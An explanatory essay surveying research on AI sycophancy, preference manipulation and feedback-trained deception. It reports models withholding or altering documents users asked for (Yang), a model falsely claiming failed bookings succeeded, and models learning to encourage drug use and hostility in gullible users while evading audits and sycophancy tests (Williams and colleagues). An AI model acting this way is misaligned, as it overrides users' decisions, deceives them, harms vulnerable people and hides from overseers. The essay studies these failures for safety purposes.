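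The natural-shifts objective accounts for how people would change anyway. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* makes the related suggestion of treating the way users would drift without interference as safe. The objective avoids holding Charlie to the preferences he had in his first session if he would have moved on by himself. It doesn't help him if he would have stayed stuck, and it still pushes Derek, who would have kept his ambition if left alone.

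Constrained real-time reward rules out all influence. It would therefore rule out much of what a good tutor or therapist does, since people go to both to change.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, permits influence if every version of the person judges the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{nothing}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big]\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

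Among the policies that pass, the system selects one for which no other passing policy would be better for some versions of the user without being worse for others. This can help a user who is undecided. For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying stuck would be worst, so the system may encourage either career.

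Such agreement is rare when influence matters most. If Charlie would currently rather have no chatbot than one that questions him, his veto prevents the questions, even if he would later be grateful for them. A version of Bob that could exist only through manipulation also has a veto.

Bob and Diana also have the same payoffs, so no objective in the table treats them differently unless the designer picks a different version to favour in each case. Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. That judgement depends on knowing that Bob's case is about conspiracy theories and Diana's is about exercise, which a general formula applied to the scores can't take into account.

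### Helping people without a theory

People often help each other through changes of mind without a theory of whether someone's earlier or later preferences count. Someone may hide a friend's cigarettes because he asked her to last week, and also support him when he gives up the career he always said he wanted. An assistant may still need such a theory.

Carroll and colleagues agree with much of this, and it makes them cautiously optimistic. If people can give acceptable help without knowing what the best possible help would be, perhaps machines can too. They compare this to combining the preferences of different people, which societies manage to do even though theorists have proved that no method has every desirable property. But they reject the idea that designers can ignore the problem. Training has to score answers from somebody's point of view at some moment, so designers are choosing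 whose view and which moment even if they never discuss it.

That reply is convincing, but the comparison with friends is too favourable to machines. A friend does not usually choose her words by working out what will maximise someone's approval over the next year. She also knows a great deal about which changes tend to be good for people, and none of the eight objectives includes that knowledge.

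*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that an AI should follow a change in someone's moral preferences if the change reflects a better-formed view, but might ignore a change that occurs because the person did not consider all the information in front of them. To tell the two apart, the AI would need to know why the preferences changed.

Designers could also ask people which changes they would welcome. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues for this because users often consent to having their tastes changed. For example, someone might want a music service to introduce her to jazz. Carroll and colleagues admit that their model can represent such wishes only indirectly. Asking would help Diana, who could agree to nudges in advance, but it would help Bob only if the system asked before turning him into a conspiracy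 theorist, because afterwards he may well approve of the change.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want designers to regulate how an AI system affects the way preferences develop over time. They divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. Among other things, they ask that the person endorse any change on reflection and that the change rest on good evidence. The evidence requirement separates Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories are mostly false and the benefits of exercise are real. But someone must judge the evidence, which is much harder when a user is changing her politics or her religion.

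### Keeping up with the user

The simplest way to address lock-in is to keep updating the assistant's estimate of what its user wants. A forum paper, *static vs dynamic alignment*, argues that an AI should follow what a person wants now rather than what she wanted during training. If the assistant serves those current wants without planning to change them, it will not deliberately turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If he has already become one, though, it will keep giving him conspiracy theories.

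Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, work out what an out-of-date picture costs. In their model, *V* stands for the user's values, *M* for the assistant's record of them and *E* for the values that best suit current social conditions, which keep changing:

$$\dot V=\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V),\qquad \dot M=\lambda(V-M)$$

The dots mean rates of change. The assistant pulls its user towards its record of her with strength *α*, experience pulls her towards *E* with strength *w*, and the record moves towards her at rate *λ*. If conditions change at a steady speed, her lag behind them settles at (*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*) steps. With the paper's default settings, *α* = *λ* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant had no influence. Raising *α* to 0.5 increases the lag to 120 steps. Keeping *α* at 0.1 and making *λ* five times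 as large reduces it from 40 steps to 24.

The user may not notice that the assistant is holding her values back. The gap between her values and the assistant's record of them depends only on how fast conditions change and how fast the record updates, so a more influential assistant can hold her values further back without its record seeming less accurate. Tomašev and colleagues add that sycophancy could hide even this gap and keep her using the assistant.

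The model has no data from real users, and it assumes that conditions determine which values are best, so someone who rightly resists a bad norm counts as badly adapted. It also leaves out Bob's problem, because its assistant only pulls people towards their own past values and gains nothing by moving them towards more convenient ones. This is why faster updating looks so good in the model. Other researchers are building tests of whether assistants can keep up with changing preferences. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes simulated users whose preferences change between sessions, sometimes with only faint signs in what they say.

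Assistants can also hold users to their earlier positions without a fixed reward model. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had six language models talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive about an employee he had removed. The executive then asked for a letter or announcement that contradicted the position he had taken. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When five of the models received the same requests without the conversation, they wrote every document, so the history caused the resistance. An assistant may be right to ask an executive why he has reversed a serious decision, but withholding the letter until he explains does more than advise him.

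Some models changed the decision instead. After a long discussion of taking a company public, a simulated founder decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision. In 36, the model wrote an email that merely paused or delayed the plan to go public.

Yang then tested the effect on people, using scripted assistant replies. In a role-play about an investment they had publicly supported, all 360 participants chose to withdraw completely and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and 45 sent it. Of those 45, 11 still gave cancellation as their final intention, so their letter did not do what they wanted. The other 34 no longer did. Some of them may have been justifying a letter they had not read carefully, but the assistant may have changed what others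 wanted by writing a suspension letter instead.

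## How training on human judgements can reward agreement

An assistant can learn to flatter before it has any users. Its developers train it on people's judgements of sample answers. If those people tend to prefer answers that agree with the person asking, the training will reward agreement.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the best-known case that this happens. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave a poem or an argument more favourable feedback if the user said he liked it, and when discussing a famous poem they often repeated the user's mistake about who wrote it. The assistants also gave up correct answers when users challenged those answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

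To find the cause, Sharma and colleagues examined HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen when the others were equal. The features predicted people's choices about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

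Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and used the reward model behind Claude 2 to score a persuasive answer endorsing each one against a correction. The endorsement scored higher 95% of the time when the correction gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. The test was demanding because each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers also chose the explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users in these conversations and could not look anything up, so persuasive writing probably misled them more than flattery did.

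Sharma and colleagues found mixed evidence that harder training produces more agreement, which we would expect if reward models favour it. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, its feedback became more biased and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated fewer mistakes. Claude 2 was also already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

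### How a small preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases agreement and when it reduces it. They start from the usual goal of the reinforcement-learning step, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

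Here *x* is the user's message, *y* is an answer and *r* is its reward. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, *π*base. In this formula *β* is the optimisation strength, and a larger *β* makes movement cheaper. The policy that achieves the goal exactly is

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

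Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a weight that grows with the answer's reward. Dividing by *Z*, the average weight, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

One of the paper's sample users asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that she thinks it can. Suppose the starting model agrees with her half the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer 0.5 points more than every correction. At strength 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*^0.5, or about 1.65, so the model agrees 62% of the time. At strength 4, with the raters' preference unchanged, the multiplier is *e*², or about 7.4, and the model agrees 88% of the time.

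Shapira and colleagues prove a general formula for this shift. Let *A* be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects her, and let *p* be the share of agreeing answers before training. The change in that share is

$$p_\beta-p=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}=\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. Agreement increases if the covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing answers tend to get larger weights. In the muscle example at strength 1, the formula gives 0.25 × 0.65 / 1.32, or about 0.12, which is the rise from 50% to 62%.

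The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is small when the starting model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. A model that is confident about the facts therefore has some protection, though strong training can still wear it down. With the same gap of 0.5, the results are:

| Agreement before training | At strength 1 | At strength 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 88% |
| 5% | 8% | 28% |
| 1% | 2% | 7% |

When training is weak, the covariance formula reduces to the mean-gap condition, under which agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. When training is strong, the result depends more on the few highest-scoring answers. Suppose every correction scores 1, while agreeing answers score 0 except for one in twenty, which is charming enough to score 3. Corrections then average 1 and agreeing answers 0.15, so an engineer who checked only the averages would expect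 training to reduce agreement. Starting from 50%, agreement does fall to 42% at training strength 1, but at strength 2 it rises to 74%.

Much the same happens when engineers leave the model unchanged, generate several answers and return the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so a tiny advantage for agreement can have a large effect. If every agreeing answer scores even slightly higher than every correction, and the model agrees half the time, engineers who return the best of four answers will return an agreeing one 94% of the time.

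### From raters to the reward

A reward model learns whether agreement deserves a higher score from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects her. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the difference in average reward between agreeing answers and corrections equals

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_0)}{1-P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_0)}\right]$$

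where *y*₁ agrees, *y*₀ corrects, and the average runs over mixed pairs. The gap of 0.5 in the muscle example is what a reward model would learn from raters who choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. Training at strength 1 then produces a model that agrees about as often as the raters prefer, and training at strength 4 turns their mild preference into near-constant agreement.

Agreement can win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward than correction. Suppose three-quarters of the agreeing answers each beat a correction 70% of the time, and the rest are so fawning that they win only 5%. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average reward is about 0.1 lower because the fawning answers' rewards are so far below those of corrections. If the Bradley–Terry model fits poorly, the learned reward gap between agreement and correction can also have the opposite sign from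 the raters' bias. Shapira and colleagues show that this cannot happen when the bias is large enough compared with the error in the fit.

This bias favours the view of whoever is asking, rather than one side of a debate. Raters might prefer an answer that supports rent control when the user supports it, and one that opposes it when the user does. A dataset with equal numbers of supporters and opponents could therefore still teach a model to agree with the user.

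Raters might favour agreement because it sounds kind, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, as they do when they give a chat reply a thumbs-up. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent people, but they have not tested this. They also point to OpenAI's explanation of its GPT-4o update, in which the company blamed too much weight on short-term feedback.

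### A penalty for agreeing

If raters cannot be made unbiased, engineers can correct the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty *λ* from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=r-\lambda A,\qquad \lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the muscle example, *λ* is 0.5, which cancels the advantage of agreement and leaves the model agreeing half the time, as before training. In the example with rare charming answers, the penalty is zero at strength 1 and about 0.53 at strength 2, so engineers would need to recalculate it whenever they increased the training strength. Calculating it for every message would take a lot of computation, so the paper also derives a version that uses a single penalty for all messages.

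Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the one produced by this correction is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. It should therefore preserve most of the other things the model learned from the raters. But the correction only prevents agreement from increasing, so a model that was already sycophantic before this stage of training stays that way.

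The penalty also requires a program that can recognise agreement, and training examples in which the engineers know that the user is wrong. Without those examples, it would punish the model for agreeing with people who are right. Recognising agreement is hard because an answer can support a belief through what it leaves out, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward when choosing among several answers.

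### What the reward models preferred

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory of amplification experimentally. They took factual questions, added a mistaken hint or a challenge from the user, and generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each question. They scored the answers with public reward models that other researchers had trained on human comparisons. Corrections had the higher average score on most questions, but agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of them.

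They next had a different model write several answers to each of the same questions and picked the highest-scoring one. As the theory predicts, choosing from more candidates increased agreement on questions where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others. This may explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues found, since the overall effect of training would depend on the mix of questions.

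The 30–40% figure is less certain than the prediction. Shapira and colleagues produced the two kinds of answer by telling a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. They did not control for length or tone, so the reward models may partly have been rewarding an encouraging style. Some of the questions are also odd. In one, the user asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that would do little harm.

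### An audit of what people chose

Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited human preference data for inappropriate agreement, using a language model that follows a fixed procedure. The model first records how well supported each of the user's claims is, how open the user seems to disagreement, and how much harm a wrong reply could do. It then rates the reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Fixed rules combine these judgements to determine whether the reply agreed inappropriately.

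In one of the paper's examples, a landlord has ignored black mould for six months and the tenant's daughter has fallen ill. The tenant plans to ruin the landlord's ratings by posting fake reviews from several accounts. A reply can sympathise with the tenant's anger without agreeing inappropriately, but it should object to the plan.

Three members of the team labelled 299 replies and discussed their disagreements. The grader matched their majority verdict on 275 of them. In the other 24, it flagged a reply that the majority considered acceptable, so it probably overstates how common inappropriate agreement is. It also matched 92 of another 99 verdicts that five experts had reached together. The preference data was harder to grade consistently. When the team repeated the grading with two other language models, any two graders gave the same verdict on only 71–78% of replies, although all three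 found the same overall direction.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to three datasets: HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had used; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, in which people from five countries choose among four answers. The table compares each preferred answer with an answer it beat. The gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

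| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Much of this gap comes from cases where people had good reason to prefer agreement. If a user says the Earth orbits the Sun, an answer that agrees is better than one that argues. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. People also tended to reject answers that wrongly challenged the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, the gaps shrank to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

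For some kinds of message, people still strongly preferred the wrong kind of agreement. When users of Chatbot Arena made invalid claims about morality or other people, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points. It was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Voters on Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own questions, so the larger gap there fits the conjecture about people who rate replies to their own messages. The support is weak because the datasets also differ in users, topics and the instructions people received.

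Even sensible preferences can teach a reward model to favour agreement itself if most users in the dataset are right. The audit could not detect this because Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on the preference data.

### How far the theory and the audit conflict

The audit is strong evidence against the idea that people simply like flattery and pass this taste on to models. It is much weaker evidence against the theory of Shapira and colleagues, which describes what happens if raters favour agreement and does not require them to do so everywhere.

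The gaps of about 2 points also understate any preference for inappropriate agreement, because they include pairs in which both answers gave the same verdict. These pairs made up 85% of HH-RLHF and can't show which verdict people prefer. In the remaining pairs, people chose the answer that agreed inappropriately about 58% of the time. The equivalent figure was 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

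If the 58% applied to every mixed pair, a reward model would learn a gap of about 0.32. Training at strength 4 would then raise agreement from 50% to 78%. The 55% in Chatbot Arena would raise it to about 70%, and the figure from Community Alignment would barely change it. These estimates are rough because they pool very different conversations, while the theory applies to one message at a time, and because the grader's mistakes could move them either way. Still, they show that a preference can look negligible in an audit and matter after strong training.

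A model can learn to give in to users from data that contains no visible examples of it, which is the larger difficulty for both the theory and the audit. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. The model's training included direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They asked the model multiple-choice questions it could answer correctly, then had the user insist that it was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before direct preference optimisation and 32% of the time afterwards.

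Nothing obvious in the data explained the increase. Users corrected a fact in only 11 conversations, or 0.004% of the dataset, and none of these showed the model wrongly giving in. In all 11, both answers did what the user asked, and the preferred one was better.

Blank and colleagues trace the increase to the models that wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a small model of the same family wrote the rejected one, because larger models usually write better answers. The large model also gave in to users' objections 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as preferred, the figure fell to 0.6%. The training seems to have passed on the difference between the two models' habits, including how often they gave in, even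 though this habit was not visible in the answers.

This result is consistent with the covariance formula, which holds for whatever reward the training in effect maximises, but it shows that the visible content of the pairs can be a poor guide to that reward. An auditor who checked the pairs one at a time could approve the whole dataset. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect because the signal was spread across so many of them. The result is also weak evidence about human taste, since language models wrote and ranked these answers.

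### Rubrics that reward support

Developers also train models on scores from another language model, which judges each answer against written criteria. In their second study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant criteria could encourage agreement. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to do so, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. They did not mention sycophancy in the instructions, but the rubric for supportiveness favoured answers that validate the user's views, and the one for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

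The team paired each rubric with an opposite one that put accuracy or frank criticism first. They then trained separate copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for 1,000 steps on each rubric. At each step the model wrote eight answers to a message, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

They compared the results using SycoDrift, their collection of 3,298 messages designed to get an assistant to agree with a doubtful claim. A language model wrote the messages in the voices of 953 invented people, varying the subject, the stakes, the form of pressure and the user's openness to disagreement. In one message, a student has based a college application essay, due in three days, on a dubious statistic about campus housing and mental health, and asks whether the approach is right.

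The models trained for the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for models trained for the opposite values, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The rate for a model trained with a neutral judge was 37.89%. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at about 6 points. The overall difference grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, which fits the prediction that more optimisation enlarges a small bias.

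An average increase of 3 points is modest, given that some of the rubrics came close to rewarding sycophancy directly. It is less than half the increase the same paper reports from showing models a profile of the user. A larger model or longer training might give a different result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also chose the 20 values because they looked risky. When they repeated the experiment with 20 random values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others, such as clinical precision, reduced it.

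The wording of a rubric may therefore matter more than the value it names. For example, a rubric could define support to include correcting mistakes, as a supportive teacher does.

### Training a model to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found larger effects without using ratings or a judge. They took real conversations between people and language models and had the models' replies rewritten in a warmer style, with more empathy and informal language. The rewrites were intended to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

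The warm models made more mistakes on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average than that of the original models. The difference grew when users revealed something about themselves:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
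| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11 points |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the models picked this up from the human writing they were trained on. People often soften the truth or avoid contradiction when they want to be kind, so a model that learns to write more kindly may also do this more often.

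Further tests support the idea that warmth itself was responsible. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but controlling for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies, their error rates ranged from 3 points above to 13 points below those of the original models. The cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in other ways, so this comparison does not perfectly isolate warmth.

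Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests after making an assistant friendlier would probably miss the problem. The problem was worst when a user was sad or had already suggested the wrong answer, and ordinary test questions rarely include either.

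## Training on simulated thumbs-up: learning which users to flatter

Most people who rate answers for RLHF are paid strangers. The model knows nothing about them individually, so it can only learn to please raters in general. When a company instead trains on ratings from its own users, the rater is the person the assistant is talking to, and the assistant may have stored notes about her. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that a model trained under these conditions learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the few users who rewarded it, while giving everyone else good advice.

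The experiment used simulated users and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was a small model even in 2024. It shows that ordinary training can produce this behaviour, but not how common the behaviour is in current assistants.

### Why companies want their users' ratings

Users rate answers for free, unlike paid annotators, and the makers of a popular assistant receive ratings constantly, so they could keep training it without commissioning new data. Companies also have a commercial reason to train on satisfaction, because satisfied users tend to come back. The ratings could also help an assistant adapt to each person. The chatbot company Chai Research had described training its chatbots for engagement before Williams and colleagues ran their experiment, and OpenAI later used thumbs data in a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

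The usual training method requires a comparison between two answers to the same message, but a thumbs-up rates only one answer. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. KTO trains the model to make answers labelled good more likely and those labelled bad less likely.

### The training loop

In each round, the model had thousands of conversations with simulated users. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They updated the model with KTO and started the next round with the new version. They ended training when the ratings stopped rising.

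They used this indirect method because the language models were very bad at playing users who only occasionally press a button.

The researchers decided what the simulated users liked. They called some users gameable, meaning that a harmful answer could win their approval. In conversations about overspending, for example, they told the rating model that a gameable user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, while the other users wanted to be told not to.

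### What the model learned in four settings

The conversations covered four kinds of use, with about 128,000 different openings written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the first runs, all users were gameable. The published version of the paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), gives the average ratings before and after training:

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned | Before | After |
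|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage it | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking | Not hearing about errors | To hide failed bookings | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice on actions | Replies after a risky step they had enjoyed | To play down the risks | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political questions | Agreement with their ideology | To agree, even with extreme views | 6.76 | 9.62 |

In one therapy conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose was nervous about a food critic's visit and wondered about taking a little heroin. The trained model called this a great idea.

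In the booking setting, the tool always failed and the user could not see the error message. The model falsely told one user that it had reserved a table for his anniversary. It also learned to talk users out of booking, which avoided mentioning the error. These users were vulnerable only because they could not see what the assistant had done, as almost anyone would be.

Users who asked for advice were undecided. One, a transplant patient, wondered whether to skip a dose of anti-rejection medicine. Another language model estimated how likely the user was to take the risky step. Users who took it reported a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model being trained could earn better ratings by changing what users did. Carroll and colleagues had described this kind of incentive formally.

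Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations for harm and deception, because a higher rating does not prove that an answer was harmful. In the advice setting, they also counted how often users took the risky step. Problematic behaviour rose sharply in all four settings within a few rounds of training. Before this training, the model behaved well in most conversations, although it already gave some bad advice and often agreed with users about politics.

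Some of these behaviours carried over to settings the models were not trained on. A model trained only on therapy talk with gameable users averaged 9.56 on political questions, almost as much as the model trained on those questions. The model trained to give advice also lied about bookings.

### When only 2% of users are gameable

Many people who talk to a chatbot about an addiction want help to stop, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of gameable and other users. The model received a stored profile of each user, with details such as age, job, history and character traits. Gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other profiles suggested independence. The table compares the two groups' average ratings.

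| Model | Gameable users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

The model trained on a mixture of gameable and other users pleased both groups because it had learned to tell them apart, whereas the model trained only on gameable users strongly displeased everyone else.

To illustrate this, the team gave the model two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had been shouting at his staff and wife and wanted to stop. The versions differed only in their character traits. The first Mateo was open to feedback about his anger, and the model praised his courage and asked what lay behind the outbursts. The second believed that the chatbot's advice was infallible, and the model told him that his family and staff were weak and that he should yell at them more often.

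In principle, the share of gameable users hardly matters, so even 2% can have this effect. In the formula that Shapira and colleagues use, training changes the probability of an answer according to its reward for that message. If the message includes a profile, the best answer for a gameable user does not depend on how many other users there are. KTO does not follow the formula exactly, but it also lets the model learn different answers for different profiles.

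In a forum post with the same title as the published paper, the team argues that whether a model can learn from rare users probably depends more on the number of examples than on their share of the data. They compare this to a language model, which can learn about Paris without Paris making up 5% of its training data. If an assistant collects a million ratings, 2% of them is still 20,000.

The post reports that the amount of harmful behaviour towards gameable users hardly depended on how many there were. But their ratings rose only about half as far when 2% of users were gameable as when all of them were. The model may have given harmful answers about as often in the 2% run but made them less extreme.

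### How much the model has to know

The profiles made gameable users easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues removed these obvious clues in further runs, in which half the users were gameable. In one, the only clue was whether a user liked red or blue, and the model learned to target those who liked red even faster than it had learned to target gullible users. In another, there were no profiles, and users' first messages differed only subtly. The model struggled to distinguish the groups after one message but did better after a second. When the first messages were identical, the model could distinguish the groups only by what users said later. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

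These runs do not show that a model could find rare users from faint clues. The ratings give a rough idea of how hard that would be. If the model switches from its original behaviour to full encouragement, it gains 4.31 points with a gameable user and loses 5.37 with anyone else. The switch therefore pays only if the chance that the user is gameable is above

$$\frac{5.37}{4.31+5.37}\approx 55\%$$

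When half the users are gameable, a slight hint that a user is one of them is enough. When only 2% are, the evidence must be about 61 times as common among gameable users as among others. A profile that describes blind trust in the chatbot can provide such evidence, but a favourite colour could do so only if it distinguished gameable users almost as well.

Weak clues can add up, though. Six independent signs, each twice as common among gameable users as among others, multiply the odds that a user is gameable by 64. An assistant that remembers months of conversation could easily have six. In a talk called *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll concludes more broadly that any information a model has about particular users allows it to exploit their weaknesses.

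Useful personalisation relies on the same ability. An assistant that learns to give one user short answers and another long ones is also learning to behave differently with different people. Williams and colleagues compare harmful personalisation to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only in response to a certain cue. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but here the model developed one from the ratings.

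### Why ordinary tests miss it

A company that monitored its ratings would see only improvement, even if it looked at gameable and non-gameable users separately. When 2% of users are gameable, the average rating rises from 6.74 to 7.13, and both groups give higher ratings than before.

Reading a sample of conversations is better, but an auditor who picks 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no gameable users. If she sees one, she may take the bad answer for an isolated mistake.

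Standard sycophancy tests did no better. Williams and colleagues used two tests from Sharma and colleagues, one on whether a user's suggestions sway quiz answers and the other on biased feedback. Training with 2% gameable users changed the model's score from 0.14 to 0.13 on the first test and from 0.31 to 0.30 on the second. The test questions include no user profile, so they lack the cue that triggers the harmful behaviour. The model trained to give advice looked less sycophantic than the original, with a feedback score of 0.21.

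A better test would be to ask the model the same questions with different users' profiles attached. A reader of the forum post suggested testing the model on each user's stored memory. The team replied that such tests could take few enough resources to run regularly for every user, and would probably catch some of the harmful behaviour but not all.

The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. Williams and colleagues asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to think in a hidden scratchpad before it replied. It sometimes wrote openly about exploiting the user, but it usually argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In an extreme test, the user's profile stated that thousands of doctors were certain he would die if he took methamphetamine. Only one of 20 responses advised him against it, and in another the model reasoned that the doctors were wrong. Such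 reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it is weak evidence that the model planned to manipulate anyone.

The remedies the team tried, such as adding safety data and filtering out harmful conversations, helped only partly and sometimes led to manipulation that was harder to detect.

### Are the simulated users realistic?

An obvious objection is that the researchers built the result into the simulation. They instructed the gameable users to reward harmful support, made the booking tool fail every time and let risky choices turn out well. Williams and colleagues accept that some of this is unrealistic, but reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations. They add that the 2% result makes the objection less important, because only a small minority of real users would need to give such ratings.

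Williams and colleagues give several reasons to expect such a minority. Some people like hearing that they are right, and many rate an answer before they discover its consequences. Users often cannot check what an assistant has done, and a few may reward harmful answers on purpose. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained with RLHF learned to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues simulated their users because repeatedly releasing such models to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

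This reply is convincing about whether gameable users exist, but less convincing about whether a model could learn to find them. The simulated users were very consistent. A real person may want encouragement to drink on a bad evening and resent it the next morning, and she may rarely give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Her ratings would then be a much weaker signal, and the model would need more of them to learn which users to target.

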